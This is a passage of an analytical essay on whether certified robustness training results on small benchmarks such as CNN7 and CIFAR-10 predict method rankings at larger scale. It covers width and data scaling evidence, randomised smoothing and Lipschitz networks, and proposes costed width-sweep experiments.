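Premise 1 is true, apart from a handful of experiments on wider, deeper or differently built networks. Premise 2 is true of MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet the best tuned method still leads plain IBP by about nine points. The argument therefore depends on Premise 3, which could mean that small-scale results are misleading, or only that nobody has checked whether they are. The second claim is hard to dispute, since hardly anyone has used these methods to train networks much larger than CNN7. But it shows only that nobody knows how informative the results are, which is weaker than the conclusion.

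### Three readings of the conclusion

A conclusion about larger scale could concern which method performs best, what accuracy to expect, or whether training with interval bounds works at all.

The argument is clearly right about accuracy. CC-Dist, De Palma's distillation method, has a mean certified accuracy of 64.4% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 27.6% on TinyImageNet and 14.1% on ImageNet64, and nobody could have worked out the ImageNet64 figure from the CIFAR-10 one.

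Predicting which method will win is much easier than predicting its score. Scores can fall by three quarters from one dataset to the next without changing the ranking, as long as they fall by a similar proportion for every method. The small benchmarks give some evidence about the ranking, because methods that mix attacks with interval bounds beat plain IBP on all three of those datasets. They give little evidence about the order among the mixed methods, whose scores are too close to rank reliably even on CNN7.

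Failure on a small benchmark is stronger evidence about whether an approach works at all than success is. If IBP-based training had failed on CNN7, it would almost certainly have failed on harder problems too. Its success there is weaker evidence because interval bounds loosen with every layer, a known obstacle that gets worse in deeper networks. The ImageNet64 result is mildly encouraging, since 14.1% is far above the 0.1% that a constant answer would score. The result on the 18-layer network that De Palma and colleagues trained is less encouraging, because interval bounds certified far fewer images on it than Shi and colleagues reached on CNN7 with longer training.

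### When accuracy curves cross

Premise 3 would be true if methods gained from scale at different rates. Take two made-up methods, A and B, with these certified accuracies on networks of increasing width:

| Width factor | Method A (%) | Method B (%) | Lead of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 64.0 | 63.0 | +1.0 |
| 2× | 64.3 | 63.8 | +0.5 |
| 4× | 64.6 | 64.6 | 0 |
| 8× | 64.9 | 65.4 | −0.5 |
| 16× | 65.2 | 66.2 | −1.0 |

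Researchers who tested only the standard width would report that A beats B by a full point, twice the margin that Kaulen and colleagues treat as significant. Training with more random seeds would make them more confident. Their ranking would be correct at the standard width but wrong at every width above 4×, because the order there depends on how fast each method improves with width, which they can't measure at a single width.

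On CNN7, the closest case to a change in ranking is that IBP-R and SABR swap places on standard accuracy when the width doubles. Adding training data produces clearer cases. In *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024) supplemented the CIFAR training sets with up to ten million images, generated by a diffusion model trained only on the original training set.

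The first version of *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) includes results for SortNet with and without dropout, which switches off random units during training to limit overfitting. On the original CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, SortNet certified 39.72% with dropout and 37.44% without. With generated images, it did better without dropout in all six combinations of data amount and training length, with a best result of 41.78%.

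The second case is on CIFAR-100, which has the same image format as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. On the original images, SortNet without dropout certified 9.20% and its predecessor, the ℓ∞-distance network, certified 9.36%, so the two looked nearly equal. With generated images, SortNet reached 17.28% and the older network 10.47%. These results come from single runs on Lipschitz networks. They show that scale can reverse or reveal differences in certified training, but not how often this happens among the methods usually compared on CNN7.

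### Objections and replies

When two methods are compared on the same network, any difference between their scores must come from the training, as defenders of current practice can argue. But the result holds only for the conditions that were fixed. The dropout comparison was controlled too, and its result changed sign when the data changed. CNN7 is also not a neutral choice, since researchers developed and tuned most of these methods on it. De Palma found that distillation also helped on a different architecture with a different activation function, which offers some reassurance.

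There is also direct evidence against premise 3. After Kaulen and colleagues tuned four methods with equal effort, the methods ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 as on TinyImageNet, and distillation raised certified accuracy at small radii on every dataset up to ImageNet64. This is a good reason to reject the claim that small datasets mislead about somewhat larger ones. It has no bearing on larger networks, because all of these results come from CNN7 or from CNN7 with a wider last hidden layer. The agreement also covers only small radii and ReLU networks. SortNet beats ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but trails far behind them on TinyImageNet.

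A third objection is that width has changed scores only modestly. Doubling CNN7's width typically adds about a third of a point, which seems to leave little room for methods to change rank, but this depends on the size of the lead. If one method gained 0.3 points more than another from each doubling, it would need 30 doublings, a billion-fold increase in width, to make up the nine points between IBP and MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet. It would need fewer than two to make up half a point, the size of many recent improvements. Greater width is therefore unlikely to reverse the large gaps in the tables, but it could reverse the small ones that most new papers report.

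Some users don't need results for large networks, because the networks they want to verify are small. Kaulen and colleagues mention systems that advise unmanned aircraft on manoeuvres. The best-known networks of this kind, built for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, have five inputs and 300 hidden units each. Although such uses are a good reason to study small networks, they are a weak argument for the CNN7 benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, CNN7 takes 3,072 inputs and has more than 700 times as many hidden units as an ACAS Xu network, so its results may carry over to these small networks no better than to a large image classifier.

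The remaining objection, that no complete verifier could check larger networks, does not make those networks unimportant, because the training methods depend on complete verifiers to very different degrees. In CTBench, interval bounds alone supply nearly all the proofs for the IBP-trained network and almost none for the MTL-IBP one. If networks grow faster than verifiers improve, MTL-IBP stands to lose the most certified accuracy and plain IBP the least. With CROWN-IBP as the only verifier, MTL-IBP already falls from first place to last at standard width.

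The limits of verifiers support premise 3 because they could make the curves cross. Researchers could counter this by raising the weight on the interval bounds as networks grow, but that lowers standard accuracy. No crossing has appeared up to ImageNet64, where CNN7 has several times as many hidden units as on CIFAR-10 and the mixed methods still lead. Verifiers' limits could matter sooner in deployment, since De Palma acknowledges that branch and bound takes too long to check each input in real time. Kaulen and colleagues want the field to concentrate on networks that take little compute to verify, which would change which methods look best even before networks get larger.

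### Certificates on full-size ImageNet

CNN7 is much smaller than current vision models. It has about 17 million parameters on 64×64 images, while BEiT-large, a widely used image classifier, has roughly 300 million. The largest certified network in *LipNeXt* (2026), by Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, has two billion, more than a hundred times as many as CNN7. Larger images add to the difficulty. CNN7's layers would produce about 11 million hidden units on a standard 224×224 ImageNet image, 49 times as many as on CIFAR-10.

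Researchers have certified much larger networks on ImageNet, but with other techniques and against a different attacker. Most of this work measures the attacker's changes with the ℓ2 norm, the straight-line distance between two images.

One technique, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. Suppose that the noise has standard deviation σ, that the top class wins with probability at least p₁, and that the runner-up wins with probability at most p₂. Then the answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

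r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, r is 0.64. The guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty, because the method estimates the probabilities by sampling. In return it uses only the network's answers, so it can handle any network that people can afford to run many times per image.

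*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies randomized smoothing to BEiT-large, using a diffusion model to remove the noise before BEiT-large classifies the image. On its own, BEiT-large classifies 88.6% of ImageNet validation images correctly. The paper follows the set-up of Carlini and colleagues, who in 2022 certified 71% of the ImageNet images they tested at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

Hu and colleagues instead build a network that cannot amplify ℓ2 changes to its input, so its certificates hold with certainty. Each layer multiplies its input by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of a vector. The network uses one-position shifts of some channels in place of convolutions. Their two-billion-parameter network has 57.0% standard accuracy on ImageNet and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. A second network, trained for a radius of 1, has 41.0%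 standard and 22.4% certified accuracy.

The size of the new network's lead over earlier Lipschitz networks depends partly on which one it is compared with. At 36/255, it leads the best earlier network trained without generated images by 3.6 points. It leads the same earlier design trained with generated images by only half a point, despite having about 23 times as many parameters.

The experiments on size are more useful for premise 3. With 32 layers, certified accuracy on 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1 rose from 22.9% at a width of 1,024 to 26.2% at 2,048 and 30.0% at 4,096, so the second doubling helped slightly more than the first. On CIFAR-10, the first doubling raised certified accuracy by 2.0 points at 36/255 but lowered it by 2.6 points at 108/255, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting to a small dataset. Tests on CIFAR-10 alone would have badly underestimated the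 benefit of width on ImageNet. Depth also behaved differently than it does with CNN7. At a width of 2,048, certified accuracy kept rising up to 64 layers, whereas plain IBP training stops benefiting from depth at about seven layers.

The ℓ2 figures cannot be compared directly with the ImageNet64 results for CNN7. According to a conversion in *Position* (Cullen, Montague et al., 2025), an ℓ2 radius of r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√d for an image of d numbers. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 numbers, so √d is about 388. An ℓ2 radius of 1 therefore covers a change of only about two thirds of a grey level to every pixel, and a radius of 0.5 about one third. Both are smaller than the ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, or one grey level, that certified training papers use.

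These certificates show that certification can work on larger networks. They don't show whether interval bounds could work at that size, since neither technique uses them.

### More training data

Scaling up also means using more data, and experiments with generated images show the risk of scaling one thing at a time. Altstidl and colleagues trained LOT, a Lipschitz network for ℓ2 perturbations, on CIFAR-10 at 36/255. The table gives the large version's certified accuracy.

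| Training epochs | Original images only (%) | With 5 million generated images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 64.53 | 67.47 |
| 400 | 64.47 | 68.66 |
| 600 | 64.39 | 69.05 |

Tripling the training time gained nothing on the original images but gained 1.6 points with generated images. A researcher who tested longer training only on the standard dataset would have abandoned the idea.

Using generated data mattered more than how much of it was used. At 600 epochs, the same network reached 68.93% certified accuracy with one million generated images and 69.03% with ten million. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of Lipschitz networks, cites a much stronger effect from Prach and Lampert, who found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% certified accuracy. At that rate, ten times as much data would add about 17 points. Training length may explain part of the difference. Altstidl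 and colleagues showed each network 35,000 generated images per epoch, or 21 million over 600 epochs, so a network saw each of the ten million images only about twice.

*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) suggests that generated images help because they are easier to classify on average, so training can focus on robustness. Training on generated images alone made results worse.

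None of this work tests interval-bound training. CTBench, De Palma, and Kaulen and colleagues all train on the original images only. Altstidl and colleagues found that enlarging their two ℓ∞ networks took too much computation, so their results on model size come only from ℓ2 networks. They left out ImageNet because they considered the deterministic guarantees there close to random guessing, a judgement that looks too pessimistic for ℓ2 three years later.

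Research on adversarial training has gone further in studying scale. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million generated images to reach 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and fitted a scaling law that relates accuracy to computation. The predicted accuracy levels off at about 90%, and reaching that would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, a billion times the 10²¹ already used. A similar curve for each certified training method would show directly whether the ranking of the methods changes as computation grows.

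### Data and attackers outside the benchmarks

Cullen and colleagues argue that a lack of diversity in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet limits how far certification results apply to other datasets. They support this mostly with research on geographic and cultural bias in image collections, not with certified networks that did worse on new data, so their argument is more a reasonable warning than a measured effect. Because the concern includes ImageNet, larger benchmarks of the same kind would not remove it.

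Their main point, about security, is that a certificate guarantees that the predicted class stays the same within the box, but not that the class is right. This problem doesn't show up in benchmarks because the test images have known labels, and certified accuracy counts only correct predictions. A deployed system has no labels, and it can certify an image that an attacker has already altered. Higher certified accuracy on a larger network would not change this.

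They also complain that papers rarely compare the computation and memory that different certification techniques need, especially across model sizes. They cite the annual verification competition VNN-COMP, which runs verifiers in a prescribed computing environment, as proof that such comparisons are possible. The competition covers verifiers based on bound propagation, but not randomised smoothing or Lipschitz networks.

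Kaulen and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to new methods, other datasets or threat models beyond the ℓ∞ norm, and they call their comparison of architectures preliminary. They expect their lasting contribution to be the procedure of tuning every method equally and comparing whole Pareto fronts. That seems right, and the same procedure would work at larger scale.

### Tests that would measure scale directly

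The most direct test of premise 3 is a width sweep, in which researchers train each method at several widths, retune it at each, and compare how fast the scores rise. The widths should be far apart, because a larger change in the lead takes fewer seeds to detect. In the made-up example, A's lead shrinks by 0.5 points per doubling of width. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the change in the lead between two widths has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, because it combines four scores. Detecting a 0.5-point change at two standard errors would take about ten seeds per method and width. Between 0.5× and 4× width, the lead would change by 1.5 points, and two seeds would be enough.

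Kaulen and colleagues report how long their searches of 300 training runs took on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, using one Nvidia H100 graphics card per search. The first three rows below give their times in hours. The last row extrapolates from a quadratic curve fitted to each method's times.

| Width factor | IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5× | 75 | 173 | 182 | 430 |
| 1× | 96 | 227 | 237 | 559 |
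| 2× | 164 | 400 | 409 | 974 |
| 4× (estimate) | 415 | 1,005 | 1,010 | 2,430 |

The searches would take about 4,400 card-hours. Kaulen and colleagues spent about 1,000 card-hours verifying the Pareto fronts for these three methods at half width and 1,200 at double width, with a limit of 300 seconds per image, so verifying four widths would take roughly another 4,400. Retraining one chosen network per method and width with two more seeds, and verifying those networks, would add about 800. The whole sweep would take just under 10,000 card-hours, or about seven weeks on eight cards, and would cost about $29,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 per card-hour. The estimate for verification at 4× width is the least certain, because wider networks leave less memory for branch and bound.

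On TinyImageNet, the same searches took nearly seven times as long at standard width, so tuning alone could take 30,000 hours for a full sweep. Kaulen and colleagues found that half as many training runs usually approximated the front well, which would halve this time.

Researchers should certify every network in the sweep with interval bounds and CROWN-IBP as well as with a complete verifier. If the mixed methods fell behind only under a complete verifier with a fixed time limit, the limit would be the likely cause, and raising it could test that.

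The effect of data should be tested in a separate sweep, because moving from CIFAR-10 to TinyImageNet to ImageNet64 changes several things at once. Researchers could separate these changes on ImageNet64 by training on 10, 100 or all 1,000 classes with the same image size and radius, or by keeping all the classes and varying the number of images in each. Comparing results across the 16×16, 32×32 and 64×64 versions of ImageNet would isolate the effect of image size. Because width, data and training length interact, at least one experiment should vary them together, for example by training networks of two widths with and without generated images.

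The sweep could also test premise 3. Researchers would fit each method's curve on widths from 0.5× to 2× and publish the order of methods the curves predict at 4× before training the 4× networks. If the order held, premise 3 would be false for that dataset over that range of widths. If it failed by more than the variation between seeds, the sceptic would have the first clear example of premise 3 on the field's standard network.
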